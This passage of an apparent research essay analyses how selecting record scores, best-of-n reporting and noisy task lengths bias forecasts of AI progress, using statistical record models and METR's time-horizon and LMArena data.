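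If a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, LMArena planned to mark the released model's score as provisional until it had collected 2,000 fresh votes after release. In this example, a score that pooled those votes with the pre-release votes would still be about 7 points too high. A score based only on the fresh votes would have no selection bias, but its standard error would be nearly 8 points.

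A fixed benchmark gets no new questions that would correct a lucky top score, so the score stays on the chart until someone runs the model again.

### When repeated attempts tilt a trend

If every developer reports the best of ten runs and the run noise stays the same, every point on the chart is too high by the same amount on average, 1.54 standard deviations of that noise. This level bias makes the slope wrong only if the excess changes over time, for example because later developers do more runs.

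Suppose that a model's true score is 40% in the first year, 50% in the second and 60% in the third, with run noise of 1.5 points:

| Year | True score | Best of 10 every year | Best of 1, then 3, then 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0 | 42.3 | 40.0 |
| 2 | 50.0 | 51.3 + 1.0 = 52.3 | 51.3 |
| 3 | 60.0 | 62.3 | 62.3 |
| Fitted rise per year | 10.0 | 10.0 | 11.2 |

Going from reporting a single attempt to reporting the best of ten adds 2.3 points over two years, which makes the fitted trend about 12% too steep. The true trend reaches 90% in year 6. The forecast of that date is about three months too early if every score is the best of ten attempts, and about six months too early if the number of attempts grows from one to ten. On a 30-problem test with run noise of 5 points, the same growth in attempts would add 7.7 points, and the fitted trend would rise 13.8 points a year.

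Developers would have to keep multiplying their attempts to sustain the tilt, since going from 10 to 100 adds only another 0.97 s.

The slope can also change with a constant number of attempts. For example, developers might always report the best of ten runs while the run noise falls from 1.8 to 0.7 points, perhaps because they move to a longer test. The excess would then fall from 2.8 to 1.1 points, making the trend look too flat. Switching from the best run to the average of all runs would flatten it further.

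Little evidence exists on whether the number of attempts has grown. Singh and colleagues counted private variants over only three months. They suspect that the practice is older, because Google took first place on the Arena with one Gemini version on 14 November 2024 and with another a week later. Even if Google was testing several versions by then, the number may not have grown since.

Testing more private variants can steepen a trend even without bias. If the variants' true ratings have a spread of 26 points, going from one variant to 20 raises the expected Arena rating by 50 points, about 47 of which reflect real improvement. A forecaster who extends that rise assumes that searching for better variants will continue to raise ratings at the same rate, but doubling the number to 40 would add only about 8 points.

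## When record selection tilts the slope

If every developer reports the best of ten runs, each point on the chart has had the same ten chances to be lucky. A record, though, is the best score among all models so far, so the number of chances grows with each new model, even if nobody changes how they test. The hundredth model, for example, has to beat 99 earlier scores to set a record. Whether this noticeably steepens the trend depends on the drift.

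### Records without progress

Suppose that models don't improve at all and differ only by luck. Any of the first n models is then equally likely to have the highest score, so the nth model sets a record with probability 1/n. Adding these probabilities gives the expected number of records:

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

If all models have the same true score and their measured scores differ only by random noise, the expected number of records is 2.9 after ten models, 5.2 after 100 and 7.5 after 1,000. These counts don't depend on the shape of the noise, as long as there are no ties. If the noise is normal, the first score is right on average, but the best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the true score. A chart of the records therefore rises by an average of 1.54 standard deviations over ten models, even though nothing has improved.

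This makes it hard to tell from sports records whether athletes are getting better. *Records in stochastic processes* (Wergen, 2012) reviews work by Gembris, Taylor and Suter, who compared track and field records with what luck alone would produce. In 50% to 80% of the events, they couldn't rule out that the athletes' abilities had stayed constant.

### Adding steady progress

The usual way to add progress is the linear drift model, which also comes from research on sport. According to Krug, in *Records in a changing world*, Yang first tried to explain why Olympic records fell so often by the growing number of athletes. He estimated that the number grew by about 8% from one Games to the next, which was too little. Ballerini and Resnick then proposed that the athletes themselves improve steadily:

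score of model n = noise + c · n

The noise is independent from model to model and always has the same distribution. The constant c is the true improvement per model and is unrelated to the function c(m) used earlier for the best of m scores. Franke, Wergen and Krug (2010), in *Records and sequences of records from random variables with a linear trend*, extended this statistical model to several kinds of noise, with applications to climate and evolution in mind. For most kinds they could only approximate the record rate, the probability that the nth model sets a record.

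The exception is noise with a Gumbel distribution, which resembles a bell curve with a longer upper tail. In its standard form, with scale 1, the noise stays below a value y with probability exp(−e^(−y)). Its standard deviation is 1.28 and its mean is 0.58. The nonzero mean shifts all scores equally, so it doesn't affect the comparisons below.

The running maximum stays below x only if all n scores do. Multiplying their probabilities gives

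exp(−e^(−x) · (e^c + e^(2c) + … + e^(nc)))

A single score from model n stays below x with probability exp(−e^(−x) · e^(nc)). The two expressions have the same form, so the running maximum also has a Gumbel distribution, only shifted upwards. The size of the shift is the logarithm of the sum divided by its last term:

gap = ln(1 + e^(−c) + … + e^(−(n−1)c)) = ln[(1 − e^(−nc)) / (1 − e^(−c))]

This gap is how far the expected running maximum exceeds the trend. It is zero at the first model, because there are no earlier scores to compare, and then grows toward a limit of −ln(1 − e^(−c)).

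The gap is also closely related to the record rate. If the highest score so far equals x, the odds that model i produced it are proportional to e^(ic), whatever x is. The newest model therefore holds the record with probability

record rate = e^(nc) / (e^c + … + e^(nc)) = (1 − e^(−c)) / (1 − e^(−nc))

which is the formula that Franke and colleagues give. The gap is minus the logarithm of this rate. When only one model in ten sets a record, for example, the gap is ln 10, or 2.3.

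Because the odds don't depend on x, the running maximum is independent of whether the newest model has just raised it. The average score of a model that sets a record at position n therefore equals the average running maximum at that position, and the gap applies to both. According to Franke and colleagues, only Gumbel noise has this property.

The table applies the formula to a series of ten models. All scores are in units of the noise scale.

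| Drift (c) | True rise from first to tenth model | Gap at the tenth model | Expected rise of the running maximum | Slope of a line fitted to the running maximum | Expected number of records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0.23 | 2.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 0.28 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.9 | 5.4 | 0.58 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 9.0 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 1.03 | 6.8 |

At a drift of 0.1, the fitted line is almost three times as steep as it should be. It is 16% too steep at a drift of 0.5 and only 3% too steep at 1. When progress is fast, older models rarely score close to the newest one, so few models have a realistic chance of holding the record, however many came before.

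For a model that solves 80% of SWE-bench Verified, one score has a standard deviation of 1.8 points, so the noise scale is 1.8/1.28, or 1.4 points. At that scale, a drift of 0.1 means that each candidate is truly 0.14 points better than the one before, and a drift of 1 means that it is 1.4 points better.

### Long series

The slope bias fades as the number of models grows, because the gap between the running maximum and the true score stops widening. At a drift of 0.1 per model, the gap is 1.89 at the tenth model, 2.21 at the twentieth and 2.30 at the thirtieth, and it levels off at 2.35. True scores rise by 1.0 every ten models, while the running maximum rises by 1.3 from the tenth model to the twentieth and by 1.1 from the twentieth to the thirtieth. A line fitted to the running maximum of the first 100 models is about 7% too steep.

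In a long series, the rarity of records offsets their larger jumps. At a drift of 0.1 per model, the rate of records eventually settles at about one in every 10.5 models, and each record raises the maximum by 1.05 on average. That jump is more than ten times the true improvement per model, but spread over 10.5 models it is exactly 0.1 per model.

Normal noise leads to the same result. Wergen, Hense and Krug (2012), in *Record occurrence and record values in daily and monthly temperatures*, found that once total progress is much larger than the noise, the average record equals the trend plus a term that grows more slowly than the series. The slope of the records therefore approaches the true slope.

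The level bias remains. At a drift of 0.1, the line ends up 2.35 units too high. True scores take 23 or 24 models to rise that much, so a forecaster who reads a date off the line will be early by that many releases. At a drift of 1, the error is less than half a release.

The gap also makes constant progress look like a slowdown, because most of it opens early. At a drift of 0.1, the running maximum rises by 0.45 per model over the first five models and by 0.19 per model over the next five. This matters when researchers use the data to choose the shape of the curve. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* compares a straight line with two curves that level off, using the running maximum on each of 14 benchmarks. A bend caused by selection would favour the curves.

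A forecaster can avoid much of this early tilt by starting the fit partway through the series, as long as a model still has to beat all earlier scores to count as a record. The first point in the fit then includes most of the gap. In the example above, a fit that starts at the tenth model excludes 1.89 of the gap's growth and includes only the remaining 0.46.

### Growth in the number of candidates

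For the slope to stay too steep, the gap has to keep growing. One way this can happen is that more and more equally able models compete for each record. Let b be the scale of the noise, and suppose that m models with the same true score come out in the same year. Setting the drift to zero in the gap formula shows that the best of them exceeds the true score by b · ln m. If m grows exponentially at rate g, then ln m increases by g every year, and

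measured slope = true slope + g · b

This slope bias persists. If the number of candidates doubles every year, g is ln 2, or about 0.69. With a noise scale of 1.4 points, the trend would be about 1 point a year too steep for as long as the doubling continued.

You can't tell from the record rate alone whether a field is growing or its candidates are improving. Krug shows that if the number of candidates grows by a factor a from one round to the next, the chance that a round produces a record approaches (a − 1)/a. Steady improvement with a drift of ln a gives the same rate. Yang's 8% growth in athletes implies a record at only 7.4% of Games in the long run, and a drift of 0.077 would produce records equally often.

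Growth in the number of competitors seems to have been a minor cause of records elsewhere too. Berdahl, Bhat and colleagues collected 171 record histories from sport, games, biology and technology for *On the Records* (2017). In about two-thirds of them, the waiting times between records were compatible with an exponentially growing field of equal competitors. But the growth rates needed for this fit were at most 0.8%, so they concluded that other processes must also have contributed.

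Under normal noise, the extra slope eventually shrinks because the excess of the best of m scores grows roughly with √(2 ln m), the approximation that Singh and colleagues used for Chatbot Arena, rather than with ln m, as it does under Gumbel noise. Going from one candidate to two adds 0.56 standard deviations, but going from 500 to 1,000 adds only 0.20. Under Gumbel noise, every doubling adds 0.54. The two kinds of noise give similar results when there are few candidates, as there are for frontier models.

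The formula applies only if the additional candidates are as good as the existing ones. Ten more small models far behind the frontier would hardly affect the record.

### Growth in the noise

Noise that increases over time also steepens the trend, because luck can then lift later records further. In a long series with noise scale b, the gap is

−b · ln(1 − e^(−c/b))

Suppose each model's true score is 1 unit higher than the last, and the noise level b slowly doubles from 1 to 2. The gap between record and true scores then grows from 0.46 to 1.87 units. If the doubling takes 20 models, true scores rise by 20 units and records by about 21.4, so the trend fitted to records is 7% too steep. If b instead fell from 2 to 1 over the same period, the trend would be too flat by the same amount.

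Krug studied records in noise that grows while the underlying level stays flat. If the width of normal or exponential noise grows as a power of n, the number of records increases with the square of ln n rather than in proportion to ln n. A series of models with no improvement could therefore keep setting records for much longer than the 1/n rule implies.

METR's longest time horizons may be noisier than its shorter ones, and METR considers them unreliable. But the extra noise would tilt the slope only if it raised some models' horizons more than others'.

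Berdahl and colleagues suggest checking whether records cluster to tell whether a trend reflects progress or growing noise. They state that one record makes another more likely under steady progress and less likely under growing noise. Wergen's review shows that this test depends on the tails of the noise. Under steady progress, one record makes another more likely if the noise has heavier tails than an exponential distribution, but less likely if it has lighter tails, as normal noise does. Under growing noise, one record made another less likely in every case that Krug simulated. Both explanations therefore predict the same pattern when the noise is normal.

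The scores of models that failed to set records are much more informative about whether models are improving or only the noise is growing. The typical score rises if models are improving, but if only the noise is growing, scores spread out in both directions around a constant average. An analyst who keeps only the records can't check which is happening.

### A lucky first record

The first score in a series is a record whatever its value, so selection doesn't bias it. In any particular series, though, the first model may have been lucky, and this makes the early trend too flat. For moderate amounts of luck, the expected rise is approximately

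true rise + gap − luck of the first model

In a series of ten models with a drift of 0.5, true scores rise by 4.5, and the running maximum rises by 5.4 on average. If the first model scores 2 units above its expected score, which happens about one time in fourteen, the running maximum rises by only 3.4. The second model then has a 12% chance of setting a record, compared with 62% in an average series.

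The first model's luck cancels the effect of selection when it equals the gap, here 0.9 units. About one time in five, the luck is greater than that, and the expected rise is smaller than the true rise. An unlucky first model makes the trend, which is already too steep on average, even steeper.

When a series starts with a lucky record, the running maximum stays flat until later models beat that score, then rises at the normal rate. A forecaster could mistake this for an acceleration. The risk is greatest when someone starts a trend at a model because its score stood out, since that choice favours lucky models.

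### Keeping only the record points

The lines so far were fitted to the running maximum at every release, including releases that didn't change it. Many analysts instead plot only the models that set records, which introduces two further effects.

A plot of the running maximum looks like a staircase, with each record at the top left corner of a step, on the earliest date anyone reached that score. This is the right date for judging when a score first became possible. But a line joining the corners rises between records, while the actual maximum stays flat until the next one, so the line is too high by an average of half the difference between the two scores.

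The second effect comes from the end of the series. New models may fail to beat the last record for a long time, and a fit to the record points leaves that period out.

The five equally able models in the first section illustrate both effects. The line through their three records rose by 7.4 points a year, and the line through the running maximum rose by 5.6. Nearly all of the difference comes from the flat period after the last record, because adding only the earlier flat point, in July, lowers the slope from 7.4 to 7.2. If a sixth model three months later had also failed to set a record, the slope of the running maximum would have fallen to 4.3, while the slope through the records would have stayed at 7.4.

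In the linear drift model with Gumbel noise, the height of the current record is independent of how long ago a model set it. A record that has stood for six releases is on average as high as one the newest model has just set. Plotting the older record at its own release date puts the same height further to the left, which makes the line steeper.

The next table compares the two ways of dating the top score, again for ten models. Each slope is the total rise across many simulated series divided by the total time, measured in releases.

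| Drift (c) | Average number of releases since the last record | Slope from the first model to the tenth | Slope from the first record to the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 3.7 | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.05 | 1.12 |

At a drift of 0.1, a line from the first record to the last is five times too steep. Even at a drift of 1, where selection alone adds 5%, leaving out the time since the last record raises the error to 12%. This effect also shrinks in a long series, because the time since the last record becomes short compared with the whole period.

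Flat periods are also evidence about the rate of progress. Suppose that none of the eleventh to twentieth releases sets a record. The chance of this is 50% without progress, 27% at a drift of 0.1 and less than 1% at a drift of 0.5. Such a period would be strong evidence against fast progress, but a fit to the record points alone leaves it out. It would be only weak evidence that progress has stopped, because a drift of 0.1 would still produce it 27% of the time. Without progress, the expected wait for the next record is infinite, as Krug points out.

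Berdahl and colleagues acknowledge the same omission. When they fitted the waiting times between records, they left out how long the current record had stood, because for many of their histories they didn't know whether anyone was still keeping records.

Marathon times also show how much can change below the record. The course record in the New York City Marathon fell by 15% in its first five years and by only another 5% over the next 40. Among the top 100 finishers, however, times improved rapidly at first, bunched together in the early 1980s, and then spread out again, while the record hardly moved for much of that period.

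Counting only clear records, those that beat the previous best by some margin, makes the problem worse because a model needs more luck to clear the higher bar. In *Exact and asymptotic properties of δ-records in the linear drift model*, Gouet, Lafuente and colleagues (2020) derive how often such records occur with Gumbel noise. At a drift of 0.1, ordinary records eventually make up 9.5% of releases, and records with a margin of at least 1 unit make up 3.7%. The average luck in a selected score is still minus the logarithm of the rate, so it rises from 2.35 to 3.29 units.

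### How well the model fits real series

The exact results depend on Gumbel noise, while errors in test scores are usually closer to normal. The choice of noise matters little when few models compete. Smith and Winkler's example of three candidates with normal noise is equivalent to a series of three models with steady drift. When neighbouring candidates are one standard deviation apart, the highest score exceeds the best true score by 0.22 standard deviations, compared with 0.24 under the Gumbel formula. The gap is wider with ten models and no progress, where the excess is 1.54 standard deviations for normal noise and 1.80 for Gumbel noise. The tables above therefore somewhat overstate the bias when progress is slow.

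Heavier tails would have a larger effect. Gouet and colleagues prove that if extreme values are so common that the noise has no finite average, the long-run record rate falls to zero even with steady progress. This can't happen with percentage scores, because they lie between 0% and 100%.

Record temperatures are a good test of the linear drift model because meteorologists keep every measurement, not just the records. Wergen and colleagues examined monthly averages from 1,217 weather stations in the United States, where yearly warming was about 1% of the standard deviation. With normally distributed noise, the model predicted 1.44 times as many heat records in the last decade as in a stable climate, and half as many cold records. The observed ratios were 1.52 and 0.48.

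The model fitted the values of the records less well than their frequency. In daily data from Europe, the average record over the whole year showed no apparent effect of warming. The model worked in July and August, but in winter very cold days were more common than normally distributed noise implies, which hid the effect. Slope bias concerns the values of records, so a forecaster can't assume a noise model is good enough just because it predicts how often records occur.

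Another assumption is that true scores follow a straight line and all departures from it are noise, but real progress may be irregular. Edery, Kostinski and colleagues (2013), in *Record-breaking statistics for random walks in the presence of measurement error*, studied a true level that moves up or down by a random amount at each step and keeps those changes. Without any upward trend or measurement error, such a series sets about 11 real records in 100 steps, compared with 5 for independent noise. Measurement noise adds false records, and their number grows with the noise. If AI progress comes in lasting jumps, an analyst who treats every departure from a straight line as luck will overestimate the bias.

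The noise may also not be independent between models. Berdahl and colleagues note that only four athletes set 48 of the 55 records in women's pole vault. Similarly, a few developers release most frontier models, and a test that happens to suit one model may also suit its successor.

Finally, the model's time step is one release, but forecasters fit trends to dates. If true scores rise by 2 noise units a year and two candidates come out each year, the drift is 1 per release and the gap levels off at 0.46. With 20 candidates a year, the drift is 0.1 and the gap levels off at 2.35. Moving from 2 to 20 candidates a year would therefore steepen the trend while the gap widened, even if true scores kept rising at the same rate.

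## Which measurement errors selection can exploit

A forecaster who overestimates the noise in the scores will also overestimate the slope bias. In the past, METR's 95% confidence interval for a model's time horizon usually ran from about half the estimate to about twice the estimate. But part of that width comes from errors that move all models' estimates together, and these don't change which model ranks higher.

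### Three sources of error

Run noise is the variation between a model's repeated attempts at the same tasks. Task luck is how well the particular tasks happen to suit one model compared with its rivals. Shared noise comes from the test as a whole. If METR happens to choose tasks that are easy for their length, every model's horizon comes out too long. On a logarithmic scale the three errors add up:

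log(measured horizon) = log(true horizon) + shared noise + task luck + run noise

Suppose models A and B both have a true horizon of 60 minutes, but task luck and run noise together raise A's measured horizon by 20% and lower B's by 10%. The table shows the results on three possible sets of tasks.

| Tasks | Effect of shared noise | Model A | Model B | Record holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| typical | none | 72 minutes | 54 minutes | A |
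| unusually easy | doubles both horizons | 144 minutes | 108 minutes | A |
| unusually hard | halves both horizons | 36 minutes | 27 minutes | A |

A beats B by a third every time. Shared noise changes the record score a lot but doesn't affect which model holds the record. Selection therefore favours only task luck and run noise, the two components of model-specific noise.

This works only if both models take the same test. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares it to a school exam. If one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scored 60% on last year's, last year's questions may have been easier. The same gap on a single exam is much better evidence that the second student is stronger.

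To find out how much of the error cancels, Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models on many benchmarks. The variance of the difference between two scores is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive when the two models tend to succeed on the same questions. Wang found that on most benchmarks, Var(A − B) was about as large as Var(A). If A and B have the same variance, their covariance is about half of that variance, so the correlation between their errors is about 0.5. Selection can then exploit only √(1 − 0.5), or 71%, of the noise in each score. For three equally able models on SWE-bench Verified, this reduces the expected excess in the top score from 1.5 percentage points to 1.1.

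Task luck can still be large. In March 2026, METR recomputed its horizons without the roughly 15% of its tasks that are public. Most horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop came from RE-Bench, a handful of machine-learning research tasks. On one of them, Opus 4.6 succeeded in every run, while its predecessor Opus 4.5 never succeeded. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 seems to be good at this kind of optimisation problem in general, so its advantage is probably real. But a test with fewer such tasks would have given it a much shorter horizon.

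Few tasks are long enough to distinguish the best models. According to *How to game the METR plot*, only 14 tasks were in the relevant range of lengths in late 2025, so one or two extra successes could noticeably lengthen a model's horizon.

### What METR's intervals include

METR calculates its intervals by bootstrapping, which simulates new data by resampling the existing data. Each resample draws task families (groups of similar tasks) at random, then tasks within those families, then runs of each task, with repeats allowed at every stage. Kwa and colleagues drew 10,000 resamples, refitted the horizon to each, and took the middle 95% of those horizons as the interval.

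The intervals therefore show how much a horizon might change if METR had built a different test. METR said in January 2026 that the intervals overstate the variation between runs, because they also cover the choice of tasks and task families. They also overstate the noise that selection can exploit, because they include noise that models share. METR resamples separately for each model, so comparing two models' intervals doesn't show how much of their error is shared. An analyst could find out by repeatedly drawing a set of tasks, computing both models' horizons from it and recording the gap.

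Kwa and colleagues describe the errors in different models' horizons as "highly correlated", and they measured a closely related correlation. For each model and task, they calculated the relative difference between the actual success rate and the rate predicted from the model's horizon and the task's length. These differences had an average correlation of 0.38 between models. The success rates themselves had a correlation of about 0.7, mostly because all models do worse on longer tasks.

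If errors in horizons also have a correlation of 0.38, selection can exploit √(1 − 0.38), or 79%, of the noise that the intervals imply. An interval from half to twice the estimate corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.5 doublings, which leaves about 0.4 doublings of model-specific noise. The highest-scoring of three equally able models would then have a measured horizon about 27% too long, compared with 35% if the errors were independent.

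This rough estimate agrees with what Thomas Kwa wrote for METR in January 2026, that the error bars for comparing two models are "a bit smaller" than those for a single model. He also thought it made little sense to care whether a new model was 10% or 20% above the previous best. With 0.4 doublings of noise in each horizon, the measured gap between two equally able models has a standard deviation of nearly 0.6 doublings, or a factor of about 1.5. A 20% lead is less than half of one standard deviation.

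Repeating the runs wouldn't remove much of this noise, because a model that solves a METR task once will usually solve it again. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) measured how often all of a model's runs on a task had the same result. If runs were independent and success depended only on the model and the task's length, this would happen about 60% of the time. It actually happened 83% of the time.

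The unanimous results have two possible causes, and the 83% figure doesn't separate them. Some tasks are harder for all models than their length suggests, which contributes to shared noise, and some suit one model in particular, which is task luck. On most of Wang's benchmarks, by contrast, the difference between two models contains more run noise than task luck when each question is run only once, so averaging several runs is more useful there.

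### Running the same tasks again

If a model set a record partly by luck, its score should fall on average when someone measures it again. New runs on the same tasks change the run noise but not the task luck or shared noise, while new tasks change all three.

METR reran its original tasks when it moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute. It compared five models:

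| Model | Horizon with Vivaria | Horizon with Inspect | Change | Record when released? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes | −35% | yes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes | +5% | yes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes | −17% | yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes | +34% | no |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes | −7% | yes |

The last column uses METR's original estimates. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after GPT-5, which had a horizon of 138 minutes.

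All five new horizons were well within the old 95% intervals, and a typical change was about 0.36 doublings. If both measurements were equally noisy, each had a standard deviation of about 0.26 doublings, roughly half what the intervals for these models imply. Run noise and the software change together therefore account for only about a fifth of the variance, which fits METR's remark about run-level variance.

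The table also fits the theory of lucky records, but the evidence is weak. Three of the four record holders fell, and the only model that hadn't set a record rose the most. The record holders fell by 15% on average, but with so few models and changes of this size, that is only slightly more than one standard error from zero.

The two largest falls may have another explanation. When METR compared the scores task by task, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria than with Inspect. METR suspects that Vivaria's prompts and tools suited these two models slightly better. Such an advantage would appear in every run with Vivaria, so it isn't run noise. But it was hardly visible when METR ran three models on its new set of tasks with both systems. o3's horizon was 116 minutes with Vivaria and 119 with Inspect, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 56 and 57, and GPT-4o's was 6 and 5.

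### Measuring models on new tasks

METR's change of task suite in January 2026 was a broader retest, because it could also expose task luck. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed the definition or human time of another 53. For seven models, its announcement lists both the old and the new horizon:

| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change | Record when released? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% | yes |
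| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% | yes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% | yes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% | yes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 minutes | 101 minutes | +18% | no |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% | yes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% | yes |

On the new suite, the time horizons of all four record holders from 2025 rose, by 24% on average, while those of the two GPT-4 versions fell. These changes shortened METR's estimate of the doubling time. If luck had been the main reason for the 2025 records, those models' horizons would probably have fallen on the new suite.

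But a change in shared noise could hide such a fall. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. If the longer tasks in the new suite are easier for AI than old ones of the same length, all strong models rise, whether or not they were lucky before. A fair comparison is therefore with models of similar strength that didn't set records, but the table has only one, Claude Opus 4, which rose by 18%. The record holders' 24% rise is too close to that to draw much from a single comparison.

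Comparing the leads between models also removes shared noise. The November version of GPT-4 was 57% ahead of the March version on the old suite but only 3% ahead on the new one. The November version's record on the old suite therefore looks lucky, although METR measured the March version with Vivaria both times. Claude Opus 4.5's lead over GPT-5 also shrank, from 109% to 50%. But o3's lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet grew from 68% to 102%, and GPT-5's lead over o3 grew from 47% to 77%.

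This retest is even less informative because 102 of the 228 tasks in the new suite are unchanged from the old one. A model that was lucky with those tasks keeps that advantage in the new suite.

Even a completely new test might not reveal the effect with so few models. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, successive records on the old suite were about 0.6 doublings apart on average, or 1.5 times the estimated model-specific noise. At gaps of that size, Smith and Winkler's figures for three candidates imply an average fall of 6% to 14% on new tasks. The change of suite moved individual horizons by as much as 57%. Comparing the two suites can therefore provide evidence against large amounts of luck having produced the 2025 records, but it can't show whether luck inflated them modestly.

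### Overestimated task lengths

Selection also affects the scale on which METR measures horizons. METR normally sets a task's length at the geometric mean of the successful human attempts. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR has no usable times for 29% of the tasks and relies on an expert's estimate instead. Only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more have measured human times.

These task lengths are noisy. METR's March 2026 analysis found that 80% of human attempts are within about a factor of three of the task's true length, and 80% of estimates are within a factor of four. Very long recorded lengths are therefore more likely to be overestimates than underestimates, just as record scores are more likely to be lucky than unlucky. If METR estimated the lengths of ten tasks that each really take eight hours, the longest estimate would typically be about 40 hours. The exaggeration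 is smaller when the tasks differ in their true lengths.

If a model solves half of the tasks with a recorded length of 16 hours, its measured horizon is about 16 hours, even if people would need only ten. This error mainly inflates the horizons of the strongest models. Weaker models have horizons in the middle of the range, where overestimates and underestimates roughly balance. The shortest tasks have little corresponding error because METR timed them with a more precise tool.

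METR can't remove the noise from its task lengths, but it can add more and see what happens. This is the idea behind SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". METR first estimated how noisy the lengths are, using tasks that several people had completed and tasks that had both an estimate and a measured time. It then multiplied the lengths by random factors, with λ times as much variance as the noise already in the data. At λ = 1, for instance, the total noise variance is twice its original size. For each value of λ, METR created 200 altered datasets, recomputed the horizons and fitted the curve

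horizon with added noise / observed horizon = exp(β · λ)

The real data correspond to λ = 0. Setting λ to −1 removes as much variance as the data contain, so the corrected horizon is the observed horizon times exp(−β).

With METR's usual success curve, this lowers the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. For frontier models generally, METR suggests a reduction of about 30%, but can't rule out anything from 0% to 60%. The range is wide because the method extends a curve into a region without data, and because the simulation results vary a lot. Doubling the noise variance left Opus 4.6's horizon unchanged in some simulations and lengthened it by as much as 150% in others.

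METR also tried success curves with other shapes, which gave quite different horizons for Opus 4.6 before the correction. Afterwards, the four curves that METR could correct all gave horizons between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes. This agreement makes the correction somewhat more credible, though all four results depend on the same assumptions about the noise.

A cruder check treated every task longer than eight hours as taking exactly eight. This lowered the horizons of recent models by only 10% to 15%. Some horizons remained above eight hours, so a few tasks with greatly overestimated lengths can't fully explain the long horizons.

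The correction had little effect on models before Claude Opus 4.5. Similarly, Kwa and colleagues found in 2025 that adding random noise to the human times hardly changed their forecast. But an error that affects only the newest models changes the trend's slope. Suppose nine models appear at equal intervals, each with twice the measured horizon of the one before. If the true horizons of the last two are 30% lower than measured, a line fitted to all nine is about 6% too steep. Including every model would not prevent this, because the selection is in the task lengths, not in the choice of models.

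Other errors in the human times point in the opposite direction. METR counts only successful attempts, which excludes people who give up after many hours and makes long tasks look shorter than they are. On many of the longest tasks, fewer than half the attempts succeeded. Kwa and colleagues therefore thought they might be underestimating the pace of progress. METR hasn't combined this bias with the SIMEX correction, so the net error for the longest tasks could be positive or negative.

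METR also warns that its human times are probably longer than an expert would need in their own job, because the people it timed had less context. On a handful of real software issues, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the engineers who maintained the code. If this ratio is the same for short and long tasks, it causes only level bias.

Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task is for AI and found that difficulty hardly increases in the middle of the scale, between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. METR's formula assumes a steady increase across the whole scale. When Nguyen and Fithian accounted for this, the horizons of six models that METR had placed between 2 and 15 minutes changed substantially, and some moved outside METR's 95% intervals. The same curve applies to all models in that range, so correcting it changes the distances between their horizons but not their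 order.

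## Model choice in METR's time-horizon trend

METR mostly chooses which models to measure before it has any scores, favouring those it expects to be near the frontier, but it doesn't fit its trend to all the models it measures. In January 2026, it classed 17 of the 33 models with a horizon on its old task suite as state-of-the-art (SOTA), and 11 of the 14 on its new suite.

### Which models count as frontier

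In its study of other domains, METR fits the trend only to models that set a record. Kwa and colleagues don't define "frontier" for the original trend, but their numbers are consistent with the same rule. They called 12 of their 16 models frontier. Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 Turbo and o4-mini each did worse than a model released earlier or on the same day. If the January 2024 version of GPT-4 did too, 12 record-setting models remain. Seven of those came out in 2024 and 2025, which matches Kwa and colleagues' count of frontier models for those years.

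The rule also reproduces METR's later count of 17: the original 12 models plus five that set records after o3 (94 minutes on the old suite). These were Grok 4 (109 minutes), Claude Opus 4.1 (114), GPT-5 (138), GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (173) and Claude Opus 4.5 (289). METR's SOTA models are therefore almost certainly records in the strict sense, and the trend includes any luck that helped them qualify.

Some of the models in the fit qualified narrowly. Claude Opus 4.1 beat Grok 4 by 5%, and GPT-4o beat the November 2023 version of GPT-4 by 7%. Two equally able models can easily differ by a factor of 1.5 on METR's tasks, so slightly different luck would have removed Claude Opus 4.1 or GPT-4o from the fit.

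The share of models that set records gives a rough estimate of the luck in their scores. In the linear drift model with Gumbel noise, the average luck in a record is the noise scale times minus the logarithm of this share. The model-specific noise estimated earlier, about 0.4 doublings, corresponds to a noise scale of 0.31 doublings.

- With 17 records among 33 models, the average luck is 0.31 × 0.66, or 0.21 doublings. Record horizons are then about 15% too long.
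- With 11 records among 14 models, it is 0.31 × 0.24, or 0.08 doublings, which makes them about 5% too long.

The first figure is probably too high, because the 33 models include several that METR measured for other reasons and that had little chance of setting a record. Including them lowers the record rate but doesn't increase how much luck contributed to the record scores. The second figure is probably too low, because METR skipped some weaker models when it moved to the new suite.

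### A fit to all models

Kwa and colleagues plotted the horizons of all 16 models but reported no trend line through them. METR's January announcement lists enough old-suite horizons to try this for ten models released in 2025:

| Model | Release | Horizon | Record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February | 56 minutes | yes |
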